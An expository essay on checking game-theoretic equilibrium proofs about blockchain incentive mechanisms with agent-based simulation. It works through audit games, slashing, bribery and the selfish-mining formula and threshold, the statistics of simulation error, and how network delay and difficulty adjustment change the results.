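# Agent-based simulation as a check on equilibrium proofs in crypto-economic mechanism design

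## What does an equilibrium proof about a token system claim, and why simulate it as well?

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions with no central operator, and many computers keep identical copies of it. New transactions enter the ledger in batches called blocks, each of which points to the one before it. Strangers produce the next block and check the last one in return for tokens, the currency that the ledger issues and tracks. A crypto-economic mechanism is a set of protocol rules that uses payments, deposits and penalties to make a desired behaviour profitable.

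Bitcoin, the oldest of these systems, uses proof-of-work, in which computers called miners race to solve a puzzle by brute-force calculation. The winner adds a block to the chain and collects new coins plus the fees users attached to their transactions. When two versions of the chain compete, honest participants follow the one with the most work behind it. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras explain in *PREStO* (2019) that the honest chain therefore outgrows every rival as long as honest parties hold more than half of the computing power.

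Ethereum and many later systems use proof-of-stake, in which a participant, called a validator, locks up a deposit of tokens (its stake) for the right to propose and vote on blocks. If software can prove a fault, such as signing two conflicting blocks, the protocol confiscates some or all of the deposit. This is called slashing. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) point out in *STAKESURE* that slashing penalizes only the culprit, and that proof-of-work has no equivalent short of burning a cheating miner's machines.

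A security proof for a token system assumes that at most some fraction of the validators, often a third, misbehaves, and derives that the ledger stays consistent. It doesn't explain why the rest would behave. Deb and colleagues note that most Ethereum validators run modified software because it earns them extra income from an auction market. An equilibrium proof instead deals with participants like these, who are trying to earn more rather than attack the system.

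### The claim

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per participant, from which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Write $u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ for participant $i$'s expected payoff when it plays $s_i$ and the others play $s_{-i}$. The strategies $s^*$ form a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i}^*)$$

for every participant $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$. To prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium is to prove this inequality for the case in which everybody follows the protocol.

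The deviation gain measures how far a set of strategies falls short. It is the most that a participant can add to its expected payoff by changing strategy alone:

$$\varepsilon_i(s) = \max_{s_i'} u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), a survey of game theory done with simulators, calls this quantity regret. At an exact equilibrium, every participant's regret is zero. If $\varepsilon_i(s) \le \varepsilon$ for every participant, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium. Since ε has the same units as the payoffs, whether it counts as small depends on what participants earn and how much trouble it is for them to deviate.

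The inequality takes everyone else's behaviour as fixed and doesn't explain how they came to behave that way. In *SoK*, a survey of game-theoretic models of cryptocurrencies, Azouvi and Hicks (2019) describe an early analysis of Bitcoin by Kroll and colleagues, who found an equilibrium in which every miner acts as the reference software would. They also found infinitely many others in which the miners do something else, such as agree to change a rule. An equilibrium can also be undesirable. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) proves that a coordinated attack, in which validators sign conflicting blocks, is an equilibrium. No rational validator loses its stake in any finalised history, and none does better by changing its own part in the plan.

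### A small audit game

Suppose a worker posts a deposit $S$ and takes on a job for a fee $w$. Doing the job properly costs $c$ more than faking it. With probability $p$ somebody audits the result, an audit always exposes a fake, and an exposed faker forfeits the deposit but, to keep the sums short, keeps the fee. Honest work then brings in $w - c$. Faking brings in $w - pS$ on average. The fee drops out of the comparison, and honesty pays if

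$$pS \ge c$$

Suppose faking a job saves $c = 1$, the audit probability is $p = 0.05$ and the stake is $S = 30$. The expected loss from faking is $pS = 1.5$, so a faker loses a net 0.5 per job on average. The break-even stake is $c/p = 20$. With a stake of 30, faking becomes profitable only if the audit rate falls below one job in thirty, about 3.3%. The most a worker can gain by deviating from honesty is $\max(0, c - pS)$, which is zero here. With a stake of 15 it would be 0.25, which is then the smallest ε for which honesty is an ε-equilibrium.

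No worker's payoff in this game depends on what the other workers do, so the equilibrium proof takes one line. Proofs for mining or voting on blocks take pages, because each participant's income depends on what everyone else does.

Azouvi and Hicks describe a similar case from cryptography. An honest player gets 1/2, a cheat who escapes detection gets 1, and a cheat who is caught gets 0. The chance of detection is 1/2, so a cheat also gets 1/2 on average. Deb and colleagues apply the same comparison to a whole chain, where an attack has to cost the attackers more than it can earn them. On the kind of chain they analyse, breaking the ledger's consistency takes a third of the validators, so slashing sets the cost of an attack at a third of all the stake. Designers of economies for AI agents have also adopted the method. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists as future work a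 proof that no agent gains by misreporting and a rule for setting the slashing penalty.

### What such proofs assume

Game-theoretic results about stylised models "hinge on simplifying assumptions", as Wellman and colleagues put it, and modellers adopt these assumptions out of necessity. In *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, Axelrod (2005) argues that the best known of them, rational choice, dominates because it so often allows deduction, not because scholars find it realistic. Proofs about token systems usually rest on several of the following assumptions.

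- Everybody is fully rational. Zhang, Zargham and Preciado (2020), in *On modeling blockchain-enabled economic networks as stochastic dynamical systems*, object that agents in a real economy are not. Azouvi and Hicks bring up a nursery that began to fine parents for late collection. The parents took the fine for the price of extra childcare and came even later, and they kept doing so after the nursery dropped it. Validators could read a slashing penalty the same way.
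- The model contains every payoff, and the players know them. In the audit game $c$ is simply given. For a whole chain it is anybody's guess: in mid-2023 Ethereum carried about $410 billion of assets on $33 billion of stake, by the figures of Deb and colleagues, and whether that is alarming depends on how much of the $410 billion an attacker could actually carry off. They argue for counting only transactions that somebody outside the chain acts upon, such as a deposit at an exchange.
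- Participants are identical, or so small that no single one affects the total. Deb and colleagues give every validator the same stake to simplify the calculation. Measurements that Azouvi and Hicks cite found three or four pools, groups of miners who combine their machines, in control of more than half of the computing power.
- Nothing arrives late. *Too Late to Slash* is open about this one: its theorem holds if the chain moves fast enough to include and finalise every transaction that the plan calls for.
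- There is one round, or every round looks like the last. Brünjes and colleagues, who designed rewards for groups of validators, argued that a Nash equilibrium covers only players who ignore how others will respond to their move, and they replaced it with a condition that looks ahead.
- Nobody teams up. The definition tests one deviator at a time. Vitalik Buterin's equilibrium proof for Casper, a proof-of-stake design for Ethereum, requires that no player hold more than a third of the deposits, and a cartel can easily amount to such a player.
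- The token's price stays put. If the worker in the audit game saves 1 dollar by faking and has staked 30 tokens worth a dollar each, a price fall of more than a third takes the deposit below the break-even 20.
- The set of deviations is complete. The Bitcoin equilibrium of Kroll and colleagues came into question when others described selfish mining, in which a miner withholds blocks it has found. Their model had no such move in it.

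An equilibrium result can fail completely if the model omits a single payoff. Deb and colleagues give the example of a proof-of-stake chain without slashing, on which a successful attack makes the token worthless. A validator with stake $S$ and reward $R$ ends up with $S + R$ if it stays honest and the attack fails, and with nothing if the attack succeeds. In a model with no briber, honesty is an equilibrium. But suppose an outsider offers each validator a bribe for joining the attack, worth $B_1$ on top of its stake if the attack fails and $B_2$ if it succeeds. If $B_1$ exceeds $R$ and $B_2$ exceeds zero, joining pays better either way. The validators therefore join, the attack succeeds, and the briber pays each of them only $B_2$, which the briber can set as close to zero as it likes.

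### What a simulation is made of

An agent-based simulation is a program in which many separate agents follow decision rules and interact, producing the system's behaviour step by step. The program keeps a state, which is everything that can change, such as balances, stakes, the chain of blocks and perhaps a token price. Each agent has its own resources, its own view of the state, and a decision rule that turns what it sees into an action. Random events determine what no agent controls, such as who finds the next block or which job gets an audit, and a payoff record adds up what each agent earned. Zhang and colleagues write the core of such a program as two functions, a policy $P$ that picks an action $u = P(X)$ from the state $X$, and a mechanism $f$ that gives the next state, $X^+ = f(X, u)$.

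Chitra (2019), writing for Gauntlet, a company that simulates blockchain protocols, describes the simulation loop. The program creates agents of several types. In each round it picks some of them at random, lets them weigh their options using public and private information and act, then passes the result on to the other agents. A simulation of the audit game could have a hundred workers, some honest and some faking, with each job having a one in twenty chance of being audited. Each change of state is a transition, and the program samples transitions, while the proof averages over them.

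Slashing makes samples especially noisy because the penalty is rare and large. A worker who fakes twenty jobs in a row has a 36% chance of never meeting an auditor, so faking can easily look like the winning strategy in one short run. After 100 faked jobs, the standard error of the average payoff is about 0.65, still larger than the expected loss of 0.5 per job. It takes nearly 700 faked jobs for the expected average to be two standard errors below zero. Axelrod recommends several dozen runs with identical parameters and different random seeds before calling a result typical.

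For a game this small, the program is unnecessary. Axtell (2000), in *Why Agents?*, makes the general point that when the equations can be written down and solved on paper, an agent model is only a way of presenting the answer. When they can be solved only numerically, it is a kind of Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random draws. There are two standard tools for solving such problems. A Markov chain is a system whose next state depends, with known probabilities, only on the present one. Its exact long-run averages can be found by listing the states and probabilities and solving a set of linear equations. A Markov decision process adds one decision-maker, who chooses an action in each state, and an algorithm then computes the best choice in every state. This is very close to computing a deviation gain, which involves fixing everyone else's behaviour and finding the best that one participant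 can do against it.

Both tools need a manageable set of states. If a stake can take any whole value from 0 to 30, a hundred workers have $31^{100}$ joint states, roughly a 1 followed by 149 zeros. A simulation only has to compute the states that arise as it runs. But it shows only what the programmed decision rules earn, whereas a decision process finds the best possible rule.

*Agent-Based Simulations of Blockchain protocols illustrated via Kadena's Chainweb* (Chitra, Quaintance and colleagues, 2019) simulates Chainweb, a system from the company Kadena that runs many proof-of-work chains side by side. Each block must also cite blocks on neighbouring chains, so the chains advance in step and the usual probability arguments don't work. The simulation tested whether miners could afford to censor one chain by withdrawing their computing power from it. Honest agents shifted power towards whichever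 chains paid best. Censoring agents did the same, then moved all their power on the target chain to the others. Each of 25 mixtures of the two types was run 256 times for 30,000 blocks.

Honest miners earned about 7% more than censors at first, but their lead quickly shrank to about 1% as the censors' share of the population rose. According to the text, censoring starts to win when censors make up 50–60% of miners, but according to the caption of the same plot, honesty is apparently the dominant strategy. The simulation also relies on simplifying assumptions, several of which are on the list above: every miner has equal computing power, every block pays one coin, and nobody may withhold a block.

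### Three questions

A simulation can serve as a check on a proof in three separate ways, and each answers its own question:

1. Is the algebra right?
2. Does the result survive weaker assumptions?
3. Does the model describe the real system?

A programmer can check the algebra by simulating the proof's exact assumptions and comparing the average results with the proof's predictions. In the audit game, the average should settle at a loss of 0.5 per faked job. A mismatch suggests an error in the derivation or in the program, and it can be hard to tell which. Axelrod once spent several weeks finding out whether a strange result came from his model or from a bug.

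Testing weaker assumptions requires a different simulation that deliberately departs from the proof. Audits might miss some fakes or accuse honest workers, and stakes might shrink after each penalty. Leonardos and colleagues' scheme for comparing protocols separately considers whether a protocol is an equilibrium, whether its performance withstands changes in its parameters, and whether it recovers from a disturbance. A protocol can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

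The proof and the simulation can both be done without data from the real system, so neither can show whether the model describes it. If auditors in an actual market check one job in fifty, the break-even stake is 50 and a deposit of 30 is too small. Someone has to count the audits in that market to find this out, because neither the proof nor ten million simulated jobs at $p = 0.05$ will reveal it.

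### The case for simulating, and the reply

Chitra argues that the formal guarantees cover only participants who are purely honest or purely malicious, while real systems contain people who behave well for a long time and then turn against the protocol when the token's price moves. In May 2019, for example, the head of the exchange Binance openly discussed bribing Bitcoin miners to reverse a theft. He also notes that Nash equilibria are hard to compute, so real participants may well not reach them, and that trading firms already test strategies against simulated markets before they risk money. Chitra and colleagues add that in systems with many parallel chains, the proofs become less numerically precise as designers have to choose values for more settings, such as timeouts and limits.

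Token engineers, who design token economies with methods from control engineering, argue more from cost, since simulating a design before launch is cheaper than upgrading a live network. Laskowski, Zargham and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence Based Decision Making in Blockchain Economic Systems*, mention that Steem, a network launched in 2016, had by then gone through 22 forced upgrades, partly to adjust its token economics. They also found that building the model helped, because a program won't run until someone has filled the gaps in the high-level plan and resolved its contradictions. Agent-based modelling was already the predominant simulation technique in token engineering, according to *Token Economics in Real-Life* (2019). Not all practitioners promise realism. The Graph's *Modeling Cryptoeconomic Protocols as Complex Systems*, a project's account of its own plans, gives the aim as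 seeing how a design behaves under varying assumptions, and expressly not as building a perfect model of reality. Gauntlet and BlockScience, the firm where Zargham works, both sell this kind of modelling, so they have a commercial interest in promoting it, though their arguments can be judged independently of that interest.

One objection to simulation is that it samples cases and establishes nothing general. Axelrod writes that an equilibrium result is a deduction, whereas a simulation starts from equally explicit assumptions but "does not prove theorems" and instead produces data. A run shows that assumptions A can lead to result R, which Axtell calls a sufficiency theorem, but not how far A could change before R disappeared. Wellman and colleagues find agent-based modelling on its own "too flexible", because some choice of behaviour will produce almost any outcome, whereas the outcomes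 of interest are those that follow when agents choose sensibly. Economists have long had similar doubts about interpreting and generalising such results, though Leombruni and Richiardi (2005), in *Why are economists sceptical about agent-based simulations?*, think these doubts have answers. Chitra concedes that statistical models of this kind are "not as good as formal proof" but recommends them as a stress test.

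The objection is much weaker when a simulation finds a profitable deviation from honesty. If even a single simulated agent earns more by deviating than it would by being honest, by clearly more than the sampling error and while everyone else stays honest, then honesty is not an equilibrium of the simulated game. If no agent does, the result supports honesty only against the alternatives that were programmed. The Chainweb experiment included 6,400 simulations and 192 million blocks, but it provides no information about miners who withhold blocks, because no agent in it could withhold them.

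## What does it show when a simulation reproduces the formula?

Kroll and colleagues' model of Bitcoin left out selfish mining. In *Majority is not Enough*, Eyal and Sirer (2013) named the strategy, derived a formula for what a pool earns from it, and ran a simulation that matched the formula. For a medium-sized pool, whether the attack is profitable depends on a single number in the formula, and the match provides no evidence about that number's value.

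A block that loses out to a longer branch is called stale and earns its finder nothing. When a pool hides a block it has found, everyone else keeps searching for a block that the pool already has. If the pool later publishes a longer branch, their work is wasted. The pool also takes a risk, because a competing block may beat the hidden one. Selfish mining is profitable if the other miners lose a larger fraction of their blocks than the pool does.

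### The pool's lead as a state

Let α be the pool's share of all mining power. Everyone else follows the protocol. The pool's decisions depend only on its lead, the number of blocks by which its private branch is ahead of the public one. In state 0 it has no lead and mines where everyone else does. In states 1, 2, 3 and so on, it leads by that many blocks.

State 0′ is a tie between two published blocks. The pool had one hidden block, another miner found a competing block, and the pool immediately published its own. Honest miners build on whichever block reached them first, and γ is the share of honest mining power that builds on the pool's block.

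Each step of the model is the discovery of one block, which the pool makes with probability α.

| State | Finder of the next block | Probability | Next state | Pool gains | Others gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | others | 1−α | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | pool | α | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | others | 1−α | 0′ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | pool | α | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0′ | pool | α | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0′ | others, on the pool's block | γ(1−α) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
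| 0′ | others, on the rival block | (1−γ)(1−α) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | others | 1−α | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| k ≥ 3 | others | 1−α | k−1 | 1 | 0 |
| k ≥ 2 | pool | α | k+1 | 0 | 0 |

With a lead of 2, the pool publishes both of its blocks as soon as the others find one, and wins by one. With a longer lead, it publishes one block for each one the others find. Each block the pool publishes this way is certain to end up in the chain, so the table credits it straight away.

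### From the states to a threshold

This is a Markov chain, so its long-run averages come from linear equations. Let $p_k$ be the fraction of steps that the chain spends in state $k$. In the long run the chain must enter any group of states as often as it leaves, which gives

$$p_{0'} = (1-\alpha)p_1, \qquad \alpha p_0 = (1-\alpha)(p_1 + p_2), \qquad \alpha p_k = (1-\alpha)p_{k+1} \ \text{ for } k \ge 1$$

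It follows that $p_1 = \alpha p_0$, and that each further lead is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times as common as the one below it. Since the fractions add up to one,

$$p_0 = \frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha^2+2\alpha^3}$$

A pool with α = 0.3 spends 57.6% of steps in state 0, 17.3% in state 1, 12.1% in a tie, 7.4% in state 2 and 5.6% further ahead. Multiplying these fractions by the probabilities and gains in the table gives the number of blocks per step that each side gets into the chain:

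$$r_{\text{pool}} = 2\alpha p_{0'} + \gamma(1-\alpha)p_{0'} + 2(1-\alpha)p_2 + (1-\alpha)\sum_{k\ge3}p_k$$

$$r_{\text{others}} = \gamma(1-\alpha)p_{0'} + 2(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)p_{0'} + (1-\alpha)p_0$$

The two rates add up to less than one because some blocks go stale. Bitcoin eventually makes its puzzle easier to compensate, so Eyal and Sirer measure revenue as the pool's share of the blocks in the chain:

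$$R = \frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{r_{\text{pool}}+r_{\text{others}}} = \frac{\alpha^2\left(4(1-\alpha)^2-\alpha\right)+\gamma\,\alpha(1-2\alpha)(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\alpha-2\alpha^2+\alpha^3}$$

Suppose α = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, and the miners find 1,000 blocks. The pool finds 300 of them and gets 258 into the chain, while the others find 700 and get 531 in. The pool loses 14% of its blocks and the others lose 24%, so the pool's share of the revenue is about 0.327, compared with 0.300 if it had mined honestly.

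With γ = 0, the same pool gets only 215 blocks into the chain, and the others get 573. The pool loses 28% of its blocks while the others lose 18%, so its share falls to about 0.273. The attack now costs the pool money, even though its machines and strategy have not changed.

Solving $R > \alpha$ shows that selfish mining beats honest mining if

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma} < \alpha < \frac{1}{2}$$

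The threshold is a third of all mining power if γ = 0, a quarter if γ = 0.5, and zero if γ = 1. For a pool with 30%, the break-even point is γ = 0.25.

In the terms of the previous section, $R - \alpha$ is the pool's gain from this particular deviation. The full deviation gain can be larger. *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) describes strategies that earn somewhat more and are profitable for smaller pools.

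### Sampling the same chain

A short program can estimate $R$ without any of this algebra. It draws one block at a time and keeps count:

```
state = 0;  pool = 0;  others = 0
repeat N times:
    pool_finds = (random() < alpha)
    if state is "tie":
        if pool_finds:              pool += 2
        else if random() < gamma:   pool += 1;  others += 1
        else:                       others += 2
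        state = 0
    else if pool_finds:             state += 1
    else if state is 0:             others += 1
    else if state is 1:             state = "tie"
    else if state is 2:             pool += 2;  state = 0
    else:                           pool += 1;  state -= 1
return pool / (pool + others)
```

The program has to run long enough to distinguish a pool share of 0.327 from 0.300. If each block independently had a 0.327 chance of belonging to the pool, the standard error of the share after $n$ blocks would be $\sqrt{0.327 \times 0.673/n}$. Two standard errors equal the gap of 0.027 when $n$ is about 1,200.

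But the blocks aren't independent. Starting from state 0, the pool gets two blocks ahead 9% of the time, and from then on every block that enters the chain is the pool's until the lead is gone. These streaks average 2.75 blocks and occasionally reach a dozen or more. Five pool blocks from one streak are much weaker evidence than five independent successes.

Cutting the selfish-mining chain at each return to state 0 allows for this exactly. Jones, Haran and colleagues (2005) point out in *Fixed-Width Output Analysis for Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that a chain starts afresh whenever it returns to a fixed state, so the stretches between returns are independent. The variance of these stretches gives a required length of about 2,700 blocks in the chain, more than twice the naive figure. The rare streaks account for two-thirds of that variance. Even at 2,700 blocks, half of all runs would fall short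 of the two-standard-error mark by chance. Aiming for three standard errors takes about 6,100 blocks.

Many simulators have no convenient state to cut at, and batch averages are the usual substitute. The programmer divides a run of $n$ observations into $a$ batches of $b$ observations each. If the batches are long compared with the streaks, their averages $\bar{Y}_j$ are nearly independent, and their scatter around the overall average $\bar{Y}$ gives the standard error:

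$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{b}{a-1}\sum_{j=1}^{a}(\bar{Y}_j-\bar{Y})^2$$

Flegal, Haran and Jones (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, recommend a batch length of about $\sqrt{n}$ for a run of $n$ steps, so a run of 10,000 would have 100 batches of 100. In a year of three statistics journals, they found 39 papers that relied on simulated Markov chains, only three of which directly addressed the sampling error. Repeating the whole run with new random seeds is another way to estimate that error, since separate runs are independent even if the steps within each run are correlated.

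The program above can draw millions of blocks quickly, so there is no good reason for a short run. Detailed simulators can be much slower. Scatena, Perazzo and Nardini (2025), in *iblock*, timed BlockSim, a widely used Bitcoin simulator, in its more detailed mode. It took more than seven hours to simulate six hours of a 30-node network, or about 36 blocks. Their own simulator, iblock, took ten seconds.

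### What the original simulation checked

Eyal and Sirer simulated 1,000 miners of equal power. A pool of 1000α miners ran the selfish-mining algorithm, while the rest followed the Bitcoin protocol. The simulation used random draws in place of the mining puzzle, and blocks reached everyone in negligible time. Whenever two branches were tied, the program assigned a preset share γ of the honest miners to the pool's block and the rest to the other. The pool's simulated revenue agreed with the formula for several values of γ and a range of pool sizes.

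Eyal and Sirer's simulation was a better check than sampling from the state table would have been. The short program above uses the table as its starting point, so it can only catch mistakes made after the table was complete. In Eyal and Sirer's simulator, individual miners followed written rules, so its agreement with the formula is also evidence that the table describes those rules correctly. It would have been easy to get a row wrong, for example by forgetting that the pool publishes all its blocks when the other miners cut its lead from 2 to 1.

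γ was an input to both the formula and the program. If its true value in the Bitcoin network was 0.1, both would have given the same wrong revenue with γ set to 0.5.

Eyal and Sirer's most alarming claim, that a pool of any size can profit, depended on γ. They argued that γ could come close to 1, which would put the threshold near zero, because a pool could scatter many nodes with no mining power around the network to detect a rival block and spread the pool's own block instead. They therefore proposed that miners choose between tied branches at random, which fixes γ at 0.5 and raises the threshold to a quarter. This argument is about how messages travel through a network, but their simulator did not model a network. In the 2013 abstract, they called the attack feasible for a group of any size, but in the journal version, *Majority Is Not Enough* (2018), they qualified that claim with "Unless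 certain assumptions are made".

Researchers have to measure γ, and a campaign against the cryptocurrency Monero made this possible. In 2025 Qubic, another blockchain network, directed its miners at Monero and withheld blocks. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, collected the ties between one Qubic block and one block from another miner, then checked which of the two the next honest block extended. Their weekly estimates of γ were close to zero, which they attribute to slow delivery, since Qubic's blocks tended to reach other nodes after the competing ones. During the periods of apparent selfish mining, Qubic had on average 28.33% of the mining power. A pool of that size needs a γ of about 0.35 to break even. With γ at zero, the formula predicts a revenue share of 24.56%. Qubic's actual share was 25.75%, also below the 28.33% that honest mining should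 have earned. This measurement doesn't settle γ for Bitcoin, where the pools and their connections are different.

### Shared assumptions

A comparison between a proof and a simulation can only test the points on which the two could have differed. Eyal and Sirer's formula and program had several other assumptions in common besides γ:

- Blocks arrive instantly.
- There is one selfish pool, and everyone else is honest.
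- γ is the same in every tie and doesn't depend on the pool's size.
- The pool cares only about its share of the blocks.

Any of these assumptions could be false and the simulation would still match the formula. For example, Eyal and Sirer treated delivery as instant because blocks spread in seconds and take ten minutes to find, but Sapirshtein and colleagues later found that delay changes the threshold. Modellers use the word "artefact" for an effect that comes from an assumption they wrongly thought unimportant. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) classify artefacts alongside plain errors in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*. Comparing a program with a formula is a good way to find errors, but it won't expose an artefact if the formula rests on the same assumption.

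Simulation textbooks distinguish verification, which checks that the program correctly implements the model, from validation, which checks that the model is accurate enough for its purpose. Papers on mining often use "validate" for comparing a simulation with a formula, which makes a check on the code sound like a check on how accurately the model describes Bitcoin.

Once people trust a formula, they can use it to test new software. Scatena and colleagues did this with iblock, simulating selfish pools with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the mining power. Each size got 20 runs of two simulated days. The attack lost money at the first three sizes and made money at 40%, which they report as agreement with the threshold of 33% for γ = 0. The results do agree with the formula, but only loosely, because they tested no pool between 30% and 40%, and a simulator with its threshold at 38% would have passed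 the same test.

A match is also evidence only about the quantity compared. Scatena and colleagues report that the 30% selfish pool averaged 14.55 "successful attacks", which they define as its blocks that reached the final chain. The formula predicts about 62 such blocks in two days of mining. Perhaps their table counts episodes of withholding instead, but comparing revenue shares couldn't have resolved the discrepancy.

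*Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios* (2026) describes a simulator for several selfish pools at once, on Bitcoin's protocol and two alternatives. Its programmers checked the code against published results for a single selfish miner, where such results existed, before adding more. That order makes sense, because a program that fails on a known case shouldn't be trusted on an unknown one. But the user again chooses the value of γ. If a dozen simulators all reproduce Eyal and Sirer's curve, a mistake in the algebra is very unlikely, but the additional simulators provide no new information about γ.

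### What a mismatch would have shown

If Eyal and Sirer's simulation results had disagreed with their formula, the cause could have been an algebra mistake, a bug in the program, an assumption made in only one of the two, or too short a run.

Their paper defines γ inconsistently, which could easily have produced such a bug. It first defines γ as the share of honest miners who choose the pool's block, which is the definition the formula uses, but on the next page, in the list of revenues, γ is the share who choose the *other* block. A programmer who followed the second definition would get 0.381 instead of 0.273 for a 30% pool at γ = 0, and the mistake would be obvious. At γ = 0.5 the two definitions coincide, so the faulty program would match the formula exactly. Comparing the simulation with the formula at one setting therefore isn't enough, and the extremes are usually the most revealing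 settings to test.

*Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?* (Poinsot, 2025) reports a simulation that didn't match the formula. Antoine Poinsot went through the derivation with Clara Shikhelman for the case γ = 0 and confirmed the threshold of one third. But in a simulator he wrote, in which blocks take time to reach other miners, selfish mining became profitable at between 36% and 37%. He doesn't explain the gap. Bitcoin Optech (2025), a technical newsletter, covered the post as a reproduction of the 33% result and didn't mention the other figure, though it warned that it had not reviewed the work carefully.

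Poinsot reported one run of 100 simulated days, in which a selfish miner with 40% of the power ended up with 46.9% of the 9,806 blocks in the chain. The formula gives 48.4%. The standard error is about 1.2 percentage points after allowing for the streaks, which are longer for a 40% miner. The result is therefore only 1.3 standard errors below the prediction, which is not evidence of a mismatch. Treating the blocks as independent would make the standard error less than half as large and put the same result three standard errors below the prediction.

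The threshold of 36–37% is harder to judge because Poinsot gives no error bar for it. At 35% of the mining power, the selfish miner's advantage over honest mining is only 1.7 percentage points according to the formula, and a 100-day run has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a few such runs could easily misplace the threshold. Much longer runs would rule out chance. The next test would be to set the block delay to zero. If the threshold then moved back to 33.3%, the delay would be responsible and the program would be fine. If it stayed at 36%, the program would almost certainly be at fault, since Poinsot and Shikhelman had rederived the formula by hand.

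## What changes when delay, difficulty adjustment and uneven rewards are put back?

Eyal and Sirer's result got an angry reception on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list. In *we can all relax now*, kjj (2013) accused them of testing a model against itself and mistaking the result for knowledge of the real world. Their model had no delay, and their attacker could see the entire network. kjj wrote that Bitcoin doesn't have states, and that even if one pretends it does, "you can't simulate transitions between them with static probabilities". kjj offered one bitcoin to anybody who built a general network simulator with delays between nodes, attackers of various sizes, and decisions based only on what the attacker knows.

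This request was fair, because Eyal and Sirer's state machine does contain a static probability that nobody had measured, namely γ, the share of honest mining power that builds on the pool's block in a tie. But kjj clearly expected a proper simulator to show that the attack fails, and that didn't happen.

### Delay

Göbel and colleagues (2015), in *Bitcoin Blockchain Dynamics*, built three models, each more detailed than the last. The simplest is a Markov chain with two sides, a pool and all other miners. Blocks spread instantly within each side and take 12.6 seconds on average to reach the other, a delay that earlier researchers had measured on the real network. The state is the number of blocks each side has added since the two last agreed. If a pool with 10% of the mining power mines honestly, the sides agree 97.5% of the time, and about one block goes stale every two days. If it mines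 selfishly, they agree only 82% of the time, and nearly eleven blocks a day go stale. Honest miners could therefore detect the attack by counting stale blocks. But γ is still zero by construction, because in a tie the honest miners already have the rival block when the pool releases its own.

Their spatial model scatters the pool's nodes at random among the honest ones, so γ depends on where the nodes are. An honest miner finds a block and sends it to a second honest miner. When a pool node receives that block, it immediately releases the pool's hidden block, and γ is the probability that the hidden block reaches the second miner first. The route through the pool node is never shorter than the direct route, so the pool would lose every tie if delay depended only on distance. Delays also vary at random, however, so the hidden block sometimes arrives first. One pool node can win at most half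 the time, but if every pool node releases the hidden block, only one copy has to arrive before the honest block. In Göbel and colleagues' examples, γ ranges from 0.03, with honest miners close together and few pool nodes, to 0.93, with honest miners far apart and many pool nodes. This supports Eyal and Sirer's argument that a pool could raise γ by scattering nodes around the network.

The most detailed model is a simulation of 1,000 nodes placed at random on a square. Göbel and colleagues ran each experiment twelve times, and each run covered 10,000 blocks, or about 70 days of mining. With honest miners and an average delay of 10 seconds, the chain split 2.34 times a day. The real network split 2.4 times a day, at a delay of 12.6 seconds. This comparison uses data from Bitcoin itself, so it provides evidence that matching a formula can't.

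In this simulation γ is an output. It rises quickly with the size of the pool because a bigger pool has more nodes to pass its block along, so the original formula was wrong to treat γ as constant. Selfish mining gave the pool more than its fair share of the chain once it had over 25% of the mining power. The formula gives the same threshold when γ is 0.5.

The simulator still relies on assumptions, but it replaces γ with lower-level ones about where the nodes are, how much delays vary, and how fast the pool reacts. In the spatial model, pool nodes react instantly and honest miners don't relay each other's blocks, although relaying would give the honest block more routes too. Researchers can at least measure such things separately. Qubic's γ of nearly zero on Monero shows how far a real pool with slow connections can be from the model's well-placed pool.

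In *The Impact Analysis of Multiple Miners and Propagation Delay on Selfish Mining*, Xia, Dou and colleagues dropped the assumptions that all miners see the same chain, that γ is fixed, and that honest miners never cause forks by accident. They had to extend the original strategy because it does not cover some of the resulting situations, such as several rival blocks arriving at once. The profit threshold fell from 31% to 29% as the number of miners rose from 5 to 100, and it fell to 21% when about 40% of blocks went stale. Bitcoin's stale rate is far lower, since 2.4 splits a day is less than 2% of its 144 daily blocks. In Antoine Poinsot's simulator, delay seemed to raise the threshold instead. The direction probably depends on how fast the pool's own blocks travel.

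Delay also changes what an honest miner earns. In a simulated network of ten miners, Xia and colleagues found that an honest miner with 45% of the mining power collected 46.83% of the rewards, presumably because a miner never has to wait for news of its own blocks. The gain from selfish mining is therefore the selfish miner's income minus what that miner would earn honestly in the same simulated network. Using the miner's share of the mining power as the baseline would credit selfish mining with an advantage that large miners have anyway.

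### Profit per hour

Göbel and colleagues also found that selfish mining got the pool fewer blocks into the chain per hour than honest mining would have, at every pool size they tried, even where the pool's share of the chain went up. The attack wastes the pool's own blocks as well as other miners', so the pool can end up with a larger share of the chain but less income. Göbel and colleagues warned that this result depended on holding the difficulty of the mining puzzle constant, which Bitcoin doesn't do.

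Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On Profitability of Selfish Mining*, proved the general result. They treat mining as a series of attack cycles, each with a revenue $R$, a cost $C$ and a duration $T$. (This $R$ is an amount of money, unlike the revenue share of the previous section.) In the long run, profit per unit of time is

$$\frac{E[R]-E[C]}{E[T]}$$

A miner's machines run at full power whether it publishes its blocks or hides them, so its hourly cost is the same either way and only $E[R]/E[T]$ matters. A miner with a share α of the hash power finds α blocks every ten minutes on average, whatever it does with them. It can't collect rewards for more blocks than it finds, and an honest miner collects for all of them. So without a change in difficulty, no strategy beats honest mining.

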